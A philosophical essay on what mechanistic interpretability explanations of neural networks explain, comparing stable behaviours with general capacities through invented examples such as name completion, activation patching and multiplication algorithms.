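# Stable Behaviours or General Capacities: What Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Should Explain

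## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which continue a text piece by piece, and much of that work starts from very small cases. For example, a language model typically continues the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and it makes the same kind of choice with other names and errands. Researchers have traced the parts responsible for this behaviour in one model, GPT-2 small.

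It is less obvious what such a tracing explains. It could explain the regularity itself, which is that the model completes sentences of this form with the name of the person who is not giving. Or it could explain an ability the sentence seems to call on, that of keeping track of who did what. A network could show the regularity without having this ability. John's name occurs twice in the sentence and Mary's only once, so a network that always produced the name that occurs once would answer correctly without tracking who is giving. This rule fails for "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", because each name occurs twice, but a network that follows the events still has the information it needs to answer correctly.

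*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding causes inside networks, gives an example with higher stakes. A model might refuse a request because something inside it responds to toxicity, or because something inside it responds to the mere mention of certain demographic groups, which often accompanies toxicity. The two mechanisms might produce the same refusals on a given set of test requests, but the first is much more likely to generalize safely to new ones.

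### Mechanisms, and what they are mechanisms of

Philosophers call the target of an explanation its *explanandum*. The standard accounts of mechanistic explanation come from philosophers who studied biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its voltage. On their account, describing that sequence explains the signalling. The explanation is incomplete wherever the activity connecting one stage to the next is unknown.

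Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, emphasise function in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart's chambers contract and relax and its valves block backflow, but the heart pumps blood only if these parts are arranged and timed correctly. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that people explain things by using a model of the mechanism, such as a diagram or a simulation, and not by the mechanism alone. The model can be wrong. A diagram of a language model's parts is likewise a representation of the mechanism and can be wrong.

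Accurate prediction is not enough for explanation either. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, discusses the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations reproduced the pulse very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that the equations explained it. According to Craver, the explanation came later, as others discovered the channels in the cell membrane whose opening and closing changes the membrane's conductance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue similarly that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

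A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A *phenomenon* is a stable, repeatable regularity that researchers infer from data, distinct from any single observation. Researchers have to establish that it exists, which is a separate task. An *effect* is a phenomenon that consists of a measured difference between conditions, such as a model's preference for "Mary" when John gives and for "John" when Mary gives. A *capacity* is a system's ability to produce the right outputs over an open-ended range of inputs, whether or not the system ever uses it.

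The contrast between effects and capacities owes much to psychology. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compares two multiplying machines. One uses the method taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The second takes about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, but the first does not. Multiplying is the capacity, and this "linearity effect" is a side effect of how the second machine does it. A psychologist trying to understand the capacity might still care about the timing, because it helps to show which method a machine uses.

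Cummins, however, takes capacities to be complex dispositions. To call salt soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, which is a small law about how salt behaves, so he concludes that capacities and effects are "close kin". The capacity to multiply is like solubility but with many more conditions, one for each pair of numbers. Machamer and colleagues connect the two by starting from the effect: we learn that aspirin can relieve headaches by finding that it does.

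Philosophers of mechanism use "phenomenon" broadly enough to cover both stable behaviours and general capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that Craver often uses the word to mean roughly "a capacity or behavior of the mechanism as a whole". Franklin-Hall, a critic of the movement, takes its central demand to be that a mechanistic model must account for a system's capacity to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), she notes that the movement's advocates also hope to explain single events and regularities.

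Phenomena and capacities can therefore overlap, and interpretability researchers should not be asked to choose between them. The disagreement is about how wide a range of inputs the explanandum should cover, and how constant the behaviour and its causes must be over that range before one mechanism can explain it.

The answer affects what researchers will find. According to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism, and different choices of phenomenon generally lead to different decompositions. If researchers want to explain how a network completes one type of sentence, a part that detects repeated names belongs to the mechanism and a part that handles pronouns does not. If they want to explain how it keeps track of who did what, the part that handles pronouns matters a good deal, and the repetition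 detector may turn out to be a minor aid or a distraction.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector at each position in the text is a running sum that later parts of the network add to.

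The network's *layers* operate on these sums in order. Each layer contains several *attention heads* and one feed-forward block, or *MLP* (for multi-layer perceptron). For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights, adding up to one, over that position and all earlier ones. It then takes a weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions and adds the result to the running sum. This moves information from one place in the text to another. An MLP works on a single position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number (each *neuron*) through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the sum at the same position.

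Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at the last position ends up as

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads there + outputs of all MLPs there.

The network uses this vector to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Mary" has a logit 3 higher than "John", it is about 20 times as probable, because *e*³ is about 20.

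This layout constrains any explanation of the Mary-and-John case. The network predicts the next word from the vector at the final word, "to". The names appear several positions earlier, and MLPs cannot move information between positions. Any information the network uses about Mary and John must therefore reach the final position through attention heads.

### Intervening on the parts

One way to look for the responsible parts is to train a second, simple model, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the text from the network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner illustrate the weakness of this method with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but it doesn't follow that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that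 the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the output.

*Ablation* removes or neutralises a component's contribution, much as a physiologist blocks a channel with a drug. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Mueller and colleagues treat both as measurements of an *indirect effect*, a notion from statistics:

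IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *x* is the input, *m* is a measure of the output, and *z* is the component under test. The first term is the measure on an ordinary run, where the component takes its natural value z₁. The second is the measure on the same input when the experimenter forces the component to a different value z₂. The experimenter can take z₂ from another input with the opposite answer, use an average over many inputs, or set it to zero.

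In this example, which uses invented numbers, *m* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and H is one attention head. The altered sentence is the original with Mary as the giver, so the right answer becomes "John".

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, nothing changed | 16.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Altered sentence, nothing changed | 13.0 | 16.0 | −3.0 |
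| Original sentence, H's output taken from the altered run | 15.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| Original sentence, H's output set to zero | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

Patching lowers the difference from 3.0 to 1.0, an indirect effect of 2.0. The total change between the two sentences is 6.0, so changing this one head produces a third of it. Setting the head to zero has a larger effect, 2.6. Both results can be right, because H might also favour whichever name comes first in the sentence by a constant amount. Mary comes first in both versions, so patching leaves that effect in place, whereas zeroing removes it too. Patching here isolates what H contributes to the difference between the two sentences, which is usually what experimenters want to measure.

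Adding such numbers up can be misleading, because later parts of the network take the changed sum as their input and may respond to it. If two heads have an effect of 2.0 each, patching both could lower the difference by 5.0, or by only 2.5.

### Circuits, faithfulness and features

Researchers repeat such tests over many components to identify a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. They can check this claim by neutralising everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with that of the full network. *Faithfulness* is how closely the two results match on a chosen measure. If the full network averages a difference of 3.0 over the test sentences and the circuit alone averages 2.7, one common calculation gives a faithfulness of 90%.

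That figure depends on all the choices behind it. With two test sentences, for example, the full network might have a difference of 3.0 on each, while the circuit alone has 5.0 on one and 1.0 on the other. The averages are then equal, even though the circuit is off by 2.0 on both sentences. The figure also depends on how one neutralises the rest of the network, for the same reason that zeroing and patching gave different results for H.

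Before testing parts, researchers have to decide which parts to test, and this is difficult. Franklin-Hall illustrates the problem with a neuron divided into four chunks from one end to the other. A signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the cell releases its transmitter. This description is true, causal and about organised parts, but it explains almost nothing. She calls this a carving error and argues that the mechanists have not supplied a rule that excludes it. Anyone could make the same error with a transformer by cutting it into four blocks of layers.

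Heads and neurons are more promising parts, and the network's architecture already defines them. But Mueller and colleagues point out that the properties people can understand often don't match single neurons or groups of neurons. Testing every group would also be impractical, since *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. Many researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions in the space of a layer's activity. Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "this name has occurred before". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. Mueller and colleagues class this method as correlational. A feature found this way is a candidate part, and showing that it has any effect requires an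 intervention.

### Choices that come before the experiment

The formula for the indirect effect contains a measure *m* and an input *x* but does not specify either. Before a circuit study can begin, researchers have to decide which behaviour to study, on which inputs, and by what measure. These decisions are more than technical settings, because together they determine what the study explains.

If Mary always comes first in the test sentences and John is always the giver, a network that only copies the first name would score perfectly, and researchers might mistake its copying circuit for something more interesting. Adding "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" would reveal the copying, because the first name is now the wrong answer. The larger set still can't distinguish a network that follows events from one that picks the name that appears only once. Telling these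 apart requires sentences like the one about thirsty Mary.

The choice of measure also affects what a study explains. Suppose a component raises the logits of both names by 4. Without it, the logits fall from 16 and 13 to 12 and 9. The difference is still 3, so a study that uses the logit difference will give this component an effect of zero and leave it out of the circuit. Yet the component may be a large part of why the network produces a person's name rather than "the" or "his". A study that used the probability of "Mary" would probably include it. The first study explains the choice between two names and the second explains the production of a particular name, so neither is mistaken. But a reader who sees only the phrase "name completion" cannot tell which of these a study has explained.

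Craver holds that a mechanistic explanation must begin with an accurate and complete characterisation of the phenomenon, including the conditions under which it fails to occur, how it varies with its background, and how it behaves in unnatural laboratory conditions. For the nerve pulse, that means knowing, for instance, that a toxin which blocks sodium channels abolishes it. For the Mary-and-John sentence, it would mean knowing what the network does when both names occur twice, when a third person arrives, or when a pronoun replaces a name. By this standard, even the narrow explanandum is wider than the template sentences with which a study usually starts, because describing where the regularity breaks down requires inputs outside the template.

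## How a behaviour is established as a stable phenomenon

When a network completes the Mary-and-John sentence with "Mary", it produces a single output. A circuit study aims to explain the network's general tendency to answer this way. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, gave an influential account of how researchers get from one to the other. They call the recorded results of particular observations *data*, and argue that scientific theories typically explain phenomena rather than data, which are evidence that the phenomena exist.

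### Scattered readings and the melting point of lead

Their main example is the textbook statement that lead melts at 327 °C. One way to measure this is to put powdered lead in a very thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at exactly the temperature of the lead, the sample may be impure, and the observer may react a moment late. So even with good equipment the readings differ slightly, and none has to equal the true melting point.

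To estimate the melting point from the readings, the experimenter has to make assumptions about the errors. If the causes of variation act independently, are roughly equal in size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together, the readings will be roughly normally distributed and their mean will be a good estimate. The experimenter can then report, for example, 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, where the second number is the standard error. These assumptions cover only random error. If the sensor always reads two degrees low, the mean will also be two degrees low, however many readings the experimenter takes.

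A theory of lead's crystal structure can explain why lead melts at around 327 °C, but not why one reading was 327.8 °C, because the reading also depended on the tube, the sensor and the observer's attention. According to Bogen and Woodward, phenomena arise from a manageably small number of causes and recur in many settings, whereas each item of data depends on many causes specific to one experiment.

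Bogen and Woodward test whether a phenomenon is genuine by checking whether different procedures detect it. In 1973, for example, physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles. One laboratory relied on about 100 of some 290,000 bubble chamber photographs, and the other, in a crucial run, on 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward suspect that an alleged phenomenon is an artefact if it shows up in only one very specialised body of data or changes greatly with the method of detection.

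Unlike repeated measurements of lead samples, the logits of a language model with fixed weights are the same every time it is given the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. They vary when researchers change the prompt, for instance by using different names. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.0 in one sentence, but "Anna" exceeds "Tom" by only 1.8 in the next, something in the network must be responding to the names. Averaging over names may still be sensible for someone interested in the sentence form, but it removes real variation in the network's behaviour, not measurement error.

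### What researchers stabilise

Researchers often have to work hard to make a regularity appear at all. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in 1983 that "to experiment is to create, produce, refine and stabilize phenomena", and he thought that most of the phenomena physicists study rarely occur outside the laboratory. An example is the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a conductor carrying a current through a magnetic field. Bogen and Woodward accept that some phenomena depend on the laboratory in this way, but they think this is more characteristic of data.

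Feest (2011), in *What exactly is stabilized when phenomena are stabilized?*, argues that the two views are compatible. A single experiment cannot create a regularity, because a regularity recurs. It creates data, which researchers classify as instances of a regularity. In *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences* (2017), she adds that experimental effects count as phenomena if they are stable and repeatable, even when they are quite local. Name completion meets that standard, even though researchers test it on hundreds of sentences about pairs of people running errands, a collection hardly anyone would write outside a laboratory.

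Feest holds that stabilising a phenomenon takes both skill and validation. Skill includes recognising when an experiment has worked, and validation means showing that the result is not an artefact. She imagines that the astronomer Caroline Herschel, who was very good at identifying planets through a telescope, had been picking out a systematic flaw of the instrument. Herschel would still have had a skill, since her classifications weren't random, but she would have been wrong about what she had found. Someone who has found a prompt that works every time could likewise have a skill but be wrong about what they have found.

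Feest's main example is the chunking effect in memory research. People remember more items when they group them, so 661-8-400 is easier to remember than 6-6-1-8-4-0-0. To show that the effect is robust, psychologists have to vary the people, the materials and the type of memory test. But with each variation, they must ask whether the new experiment still produces the same effect. If grouping also helps people remember words, this could be chunking again, or people could be processing the words more deeply.

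Feest thinks that to settle this, researchers have to look beyond *surface regularities*, the patterns in the data, and make assumptions about a *hidden regularity* that causes the pattern, such as a grouping process in short-term memory. This looks circular, because researchers also learn about the grouping process from chunking experiments. She answers that they can revise their accounts of both regularities as they go. If a task that demands attention greatly reduced people's ability to chunk, psychologists might reclassify chunking as a phenomenon of attention. If patients with known memory impairments did well on some chunking tasks and badly on others, psychologists might divide chunking into several effects. She concludes that researchers stabilise the fit between surface and hidden regularities.

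The same problem comes up with the Mary-and-John sentence. Suppose the effect weakens when "the nurse" and "the pilot" replace the names. This could be a limit on the original regularity, or the new sentences could involve something else. A researcher who suspects that the network detects repeated names will expect the change to matter. One who thinks it follows events will be more surprised and probably look for a fault in the new sentences first.

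### One name, several protocols

The test of detecting a phenomenon by different procedures only works if the procedures detect the same thing. Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, doubts that neuroscientists can take this for granted. One of her cases is "social recognition memory" in mice, the ability to recognise another mouse after meeting it once. She compares how two laboratories tested it:

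| | Kogan and colleagues (2000) | Richter and colleagues (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting with a young mouse | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Delay | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Test | 2 minutes with the same young mouse | 4 minutes with the same young mouse and an unfamiliar one |
| Age of the adult mice | 4–8 months | 9–16 weeks |

The laboratories also used different strains of mice. Kogan's group timed how long the adult spent sniffing, grooming and following the young mouse, and counted it as a failure of memory if the adult was no less interested on the second day. Richter's group gave the adult a choice between a familiar and an unfamiliar mouse. An adult might lose interest in a mouse it has met before without preferring a stranger when both are present. Sullivan considers it an open question whether the two groups studied the same phenomenon.

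She also thinks that similar results can hide the problem. Richter's group cited differences in procedure to explain why some of their findings disagreed with a third laboratory's, but did not mention how their procedure differed from Kogan's, whose data resembled theirs. But similar data don't guarantee similar processes. In slices of rat or mouse brain, for example, the strength and frequency of stimulation can affect which chemical pathway a cell uses to activate a given molecule, so the procedure may help determine which mechanism researchers find.

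Sullivan uses this argument against Craver's view that findings from different fields gradually fill in one mechanism, and against the more reductive view that molecular findings will replace psychological explanations. Her examples show that researchers have to check whether two protocols agree before combining their findings, not that such integration is impossible. A laboratory could do this check by running both protocols on the same strain of mouse.

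It is fairly easy to check whether different protocols measure the same phenomenon in a language model, because researchers can run many protocols on the same network. One group might study "addition" by asking for the sum as free text, and another by asking the network to choose among four lettered options. The second task also requires the network to match a number to a letter, and it lets the network succeed by ruling out implausible options. If the network gets the same problems right in both formats, that is some evidence that the groups are studying a common phenomenon. If it doesn't, they should use different names for what they study.

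### Which pattern counts

So far the assumption has been that there is a definite phenomenon in the data for researchers to find. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, rejects it. Any set of data, he points out, is the sum of a pattern and whatever is left over:

E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)

Here E(x) is the data, A(x) is a pattern and R_A(x) is the remainder, or noise. One could instead choose another pattern B(x), with a different remainder R_B(x), and so on without end. Bogen and Woodward see a horizontal line in the lead readings, with some scatter around it. But with a different amount of noise, the same readings also fit a curve on which the melting point varies with air pressure or a magnetic field. McAllister argues that the data give no reason to prefer the horizontal line, and that investigators settle what the phenomenon is by deciding how much noise to tolerate.

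He anticipates several replies. Bogen and Woodward could say that the patterns that matter are the stable ones, which also appear in larger data sets, but a larger set contains infinitely many patterns too. They could instead choose the patterns that phenomena cause, but presumably phenomena cause all patterns to some extent. It would be circular for them to choose the patterns that good theories explain, because they have said that phenomena are what theories explain.

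The dispute affects how strongly evidence can support a theory. According to *Data and phenomena* (2000), a comment on McAllister's critique, on his view phenomena become theory-laden, and so does the support they give to theories. In *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, Apel (2011) rejects one of McAllister's premises, the reading of Bogen and Woodward that identifies phenomena with patterns in data sets. Even without that premise, researchers still have to decide which patterns to treat as evidence of a phenomenon.

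In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) concludes that if any pattern is real, all patterns are. One of his examples is the height of the sea. The surface is about 20 kilometres farther from the earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, which oceanographers attribute to local factors such as currents and winds. Someone studying the earth's rotation treats the two smaller differences as noise, including the one that someone studying currents would want to explain.

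The example supports the modest claim that one set of data can contain evidence of several phenomena, and that investigators choose which to study according to their interests. The claim that every pattern is equally real is much harder to accept, because many patterns that fit existing data fail to predict new data. A wiggly curve drawn through twenty thermometer readings will usually predict the twenty-first badly. McAllister is right that infinitely many patterns will fit all the readings at any stage, so prediction can't single out one. But it can rule out many, provided researchers say beforehand how large a deviation they will accept.

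### An average of 95%

The choice between pattern and noise has practical consequences for circuit studies. Suppose researchers test a network on ten sentence templates, with 100 sentences from each, and it picks the right name 95% of the time. They might describe the phenomenon as "the network names the recipient with 95% accuracy" and treat the remaining 5% as noise. In fact, in this invented case, it is right on every sentence from nine of the templates and on half of the sentences from the tenth:

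(9 × 100% + 1 × 50%) / 10 = 95%

No template has an accuracy of 95%. In McAllister's terms, "95% everywhere" leaves a remainder of +5 points on nine templates and −45 on the other, while "100% on nine templates, 50% on the tenth" leaves no remainder. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, but they lead to different predictions. If the researchers write 100 new sentences from the tenth template, they would expect about 95 right answers under the first description and about 50 under the second.

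They would not have noticed the problem from the usual standard error, which treats the 1,000 answers as independent. It is about 0.7 percentage points, which makes the 95% average look very secure. If they treat the ten templates as a sample of possible templates, the standard error is 5 points, about seven times as large. The smaller figure relies on assumptions like those behind the lead measurements, and these assumptions fail here because all the errors come from one template.

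Suppose that the tenth template is the one about thirsty Mary, in which both names occur twice, and that in the other nine only the giver's name is repeated. Then the 50% accuracy on the tenth template, which the average over all ten hides, is the most informative result in the experiment. It suggests that the network picks the name that occurs once, and that it has no reliable way to choose when neither does. The 50% might itself be an average. If the network picks whichever name came first when both are repeated, and the researchers balanced the order of the names, it will be right on every sentence with one order and wrong on every sentence with the other.

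Averages can mislead researchers about components too. Suppose removing one attention head changes the logit difference by 2.0 on the tenth template and has no effect on the other nine. Its average effect is 0.2, so researchers who keep only heads with large average effects will discard it, although it may be the best clue to what happens when counting names doesn't work.

### When to redescribe the target

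Researchers often discover that they have misdescribed a phenomenon only after they start to explain it. Bechtel and Richardson, philosophers who study how biologists break systems into parts, call revising the description *reconstituting* the phenomenon. In their words, the conception of what needs explaining "is shaped by the explanations and the models we develop". Craver and Darden describe how this can correct the mistake of lumping together phenomena that have different mechanisms, or of splitting a single phenomenon into several.

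In *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, Colaço (2020) thinks that this gives explanations too much authority. To characterise a phenomenon is to specify its features and the conditions that bring it about or block it. Evidence against the characterisation must therefore show that the features occur under the wrong conditions, or that the conditions produce the wrong features. Finding that two mechanisms are involved typically shows neither, since different mechanisms can start under the same conditions and have the same outcome. The finding does give researchers a reason to suspend judgement and run more tests, but they should reject the characterisation only if those tests go against it.

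His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between nerve cells. Terje Lømo reported it in 1966, after stimulating cells in the brains of anaesthetised rabbits with rapid, high-voltage pulses. In 1973 Bliss and Gardner-Medwin produced it in awake rabbits, and researchers widened the description to include more normal conditions. Nobody had yet proposed a mechanism, so the revision can't have depended on one.

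Evidence of different mechanisms came later. In the region Lømo had studied, the early and late phases of potentiation seemed to involve different chemical processes, and in some other parts of the brain potentiation did not involve the receptor that was crucial in Lømo's region. According to Colaço, researchers largely agreed on these results but did not consider them enough reason to split the phenomenon. They went back and compared what triggered potentiation in each case, how strong it was and how long it lasted. Many concluded that there were several phenomena across different parts of the brain, partly because the triggers differed. Researchers still debate whether the two phases are distinct.

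Colaço allows an exception when researchers can show independently that the conditions that start a mechanism are incompatible with those in a description. The mechanism can then count directly against the description, but researchers still need further evidence to know what the new description should be.

Colaço's view fits better with Feest's than it may seem to. Feest gives hidden processes a larger role in deciding whether two results belong together, but in both of her imagined cases about chunking, a change in performance under new conditions prompts the reclassification, and that is the kind of evidence Colaço requires.

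His distinction separates two easily confused situations in networks. If a network fails on the template about thirsty Mary, "names the recipient" is a false description of what it does, and researchers should change the description. If it succeeds on all ten templates but seems to use different heads on some of them, the description may still be accurate. Researchers should then look for sentences on which the two sets of heads would give different answers. If they find none after a serious search, they can treat the behaviour as a single phenomenon with two mechanisms.

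How thorough the search should be depends on what is at stake. If researchers find evidence that a model refuses requests both for being toxic and for mentioning certain demographic groups, they have good reason to test the model on harmless requests that mention those groups, and on toxic requests that don't, before relying on the description "refuses toxic requests".

### Stating a phenomenon in a network

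Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by saying exactly what they claim to have established before they look for a mechanism. For a behaviour of a network, the statement needs to cover the model, the distribution of inputs, the contrast between conditions, the measure, the size of the effect and the range over which it is stable. For the invented example, it might look like this:

| Element | Statement |
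|---|---|
| Model | One named network with fixed weights |
| Input distribution | 900 sentences, 100 from each of nine templates. The giver's name occurs twice and the other name once, with names drawn at random from a list and their order balanced |
| Contrast | The same sentence with the other person as the giver |
| Measure | The logit of the name that is right in the original sentence, minus the logit of the other name |
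| Size | On average 3.0 in the original sentences and −3.0 in the altered ones, with the right name ahead in every sentence |
| Range of stability | Holds for all nine templates and both name orders. Fails when both names occur twice. Untested with pronouns, with a third person and in other models |

The entry for the model matters because another network, or the same one after further training, might produce the same answers differently or not at all. The entry for size should give both the average and the spread across templates, for the reasons the 95% example illustrates.

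The last entry takes the most work because researchers have to look for the failures that Craver wants a description to include. It should also distinguish failures from untested cases. If nobody has tested sentences with pronouns, researchers can't assume that a circuit found on the nine templates applies to them.

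## How a capacity is specified and analysed

A table like this describes a phenomenon by recording where researchers have seen it hold and where they have seen it fail. A capacity such as multiplication covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and researchers will only ever test a tiny share of them, so they have to specify the capacity with a rule that determines the right output for every input. To explain the capacity, they have to show how a system with limited parts can produce those outputs.

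### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives an influential account of how to do this. Cummins contrasts two ways of explaining a disposition. One is to show that it follows from general laws. For example, an object released under water rises if it weighs less than the water it displaces, because the water then pushes it up with a force greater than its weight. The same laws apply to objects that sink.

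The other way, *functional analysis*, breaks the disposition into simpler ones that amount to it when they operate in an organised way. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one limited task, and these tasks result in the product when done in the right order. Cummins calls the organisation a "program", meaning anything one could draw as a flow chart. He notes that people tend to speak of capacities rather than dispositions when this kind of explanation is available.

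The analysis proceeds in stages. For multiplying on paper, the first stage might divide the task into splitting a number into digits, recalling the product of two digits, shifting a result one place to the left, and adding. One then checks that these steps, done in the stated order, would multiply any two numbers. Adding is also complex, so a second stage breaks it into adding single digits and carrying. The analysis can stop when general laws explain the remaining capacities directly. For an organism, Cummins expects to reach this point when "pure physiology takes over". In a transformer, the analysis would stop at operations such as copying a digit from one position to another, which follow from an attention head's weights by ordinary arithmetic.

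In a network, researchers also want to match the steps to parts, but Cummins does not assume that every step has its own part. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, as long as no instruction requires special skill. Stirring is a simpler capacity than baking, but it is still a capacity of the whole cook, not of one part. Similarly, the analysis of multiplication could be correct for a network in which the same components do both the shifting and the adding. According to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, the received view in the philosophy of psychology is that explanations in cognitive psychology are functional analyses. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network's parts, so they can go further and aim for a mechanism whose components they have shown to carry out the steps.

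A component's function depends on which capacity is being analysed. The heart pumps and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports oxygen and food, so pumping is its function in that analysis. On an assembly line that makes several products, one worker's skill may be essential to one product and irrelevant to another. Similarly, an attention head may detect repeated names, but to call this its function, one has to say which of the network's capacities the detection contributes to, and how.

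Some functional analyses are true but explain almost nothing. Cummins imagines someone explaining the "circulatory noise" of mammals by saying that each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound and that these sounds combine. An analysis explains more, he argues, when the component capacities are much simpler than the original capacity, differ from it in kind, and must be organised in a complex way to produce it. By this standard, citing a head that "identifies the recipient" does little to explain how a network keeps track of who did what, because identifying the recipient is nearly as hard to explain as the original capacity. An account in terms of heads that copy and compare tokens would explain much more.

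### Stating the function

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires answering questions at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the register computes, which is addition. The *algorithmic* level concerns how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. For example, it might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The *implementation* level concerns which gears or electronic circuits perform those steps.

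At the computational level, a capacity is a function from a set of inputs *I* to a set of outputs *O*. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, state multiplication this way:

f: ℕ × ℕ → ℕ, where f(a, b) = ab

Here ℕ is the set of natural numbers, so the input is any pair of them and the output is their product. The definition leaves out digits, steps and hardware. A functional analysis then gives an algorithm that would compute *f*, and a mechanism shows how a particular system carries it out.

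Many capacities are much harder to state. For the capacity to keep track of who did what, the inputs might be short stories that each end with a question, and the outputs names. But *f* must also include a right answer for stories in which "he" could refer to either of two people. Researchers could exclude such stories or allow "unclear" as an output, and in either case they are deciding what the capacity is.

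He and colleagues raise the same issue about deception, where computational-level questions include what "lying" means for an AI system and when one could be capable of it. In 2024 they judged that most interpretability research dealt with implementation and some with algorithms, while the computational level remained "relatively underexplored". They suggest that every study could state the level of its main claim. For example, "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks a matching verb" is an algorithmic one. "These neurons encode whether the subject is plural" is a claim about implementation.

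### Two ways to compute 23 × 14

The two multiplying machines that Cummins described in 2000 compute the same function with different algorithms. Given 23 × 14, the repeated-addition machine starts from zero and adds 23 fourteen times, passing through 23, 46, 69 and so on until it reaches 322. The school-method machine adds up partial products:

23 × 4 = 92
23 × 10 = 230
92 + 230 = 322

The amount of work depends on the multiplier in different ways:

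| Multiplier | Product with 23 | Additions of 23 (repeated addition) | Partial products (school method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 161 | 7 | 1 |
| 14 | 322 | 14 | 2 |
| 28 | 644 | 28 | 2 |
| 98 | 2,254 | 98 | 2 |
| 112 | 2,576 | 112 | 3 |

If each step takes about the same time, multiplying by 98 through repeated addition takes seven times as long as multiplying by 14. The school method takes about the same time for both and slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit.

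Neither timing pattern is part of the capacity to multiply. If an engineer adds a delay to the repeated-addition machine so that every answer takes exactly ten minutes, the machine still multiplies, but the timing effect disappears. A machine that waits for a time proportional to the multiplier and then prints 0 shows the effect but cannot multiply. Timing is fallible evidence about the algorithm, because a well-chosen delay could make the school-method machine match the repeated-addition machine's timing.

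Timing is of little use with a transformer because it performs the same operations for each token whatever the numbers are. Errors can be more informative. A system that adds repeatedly but miscounts by one would answer 299 or 345, which are 23 too low and 23 too high. A system that uses partial products but forgets to shift the second one would answer 92 + 23 = 115. If a network's wrong answers were mostly 299 and 345, this would count against the school method. But it wouldn't prove that the network adds repeatedly, because a network that had memorised many products and sometimes retrieved a neighbouring one would make the same mistakes.

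### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the function

These inferences assume that the system multiplies, but a sample of its behaviour can establish little about whether it does. For example, a system might take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and answer yes or no. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. Observing the system's answers for 10 combinations leaves the other six open, and 2⁶ = 64 functions still fit the observations. For any untested combination, 32 of these functions give yes and 32 give no, so the observations alone provide no reason to expect one answer rather than the other.

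The problem is worse for realistic capacities. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a researcher who tests 1,000 of them leaves 7,100 untested, each with thousands of conceivable answers. Van Rooij and Baggio conclude that researchers cannot simply derive *f* from observed behaviour unless the capacity is so trivial that they can observe or sample all its inputs.

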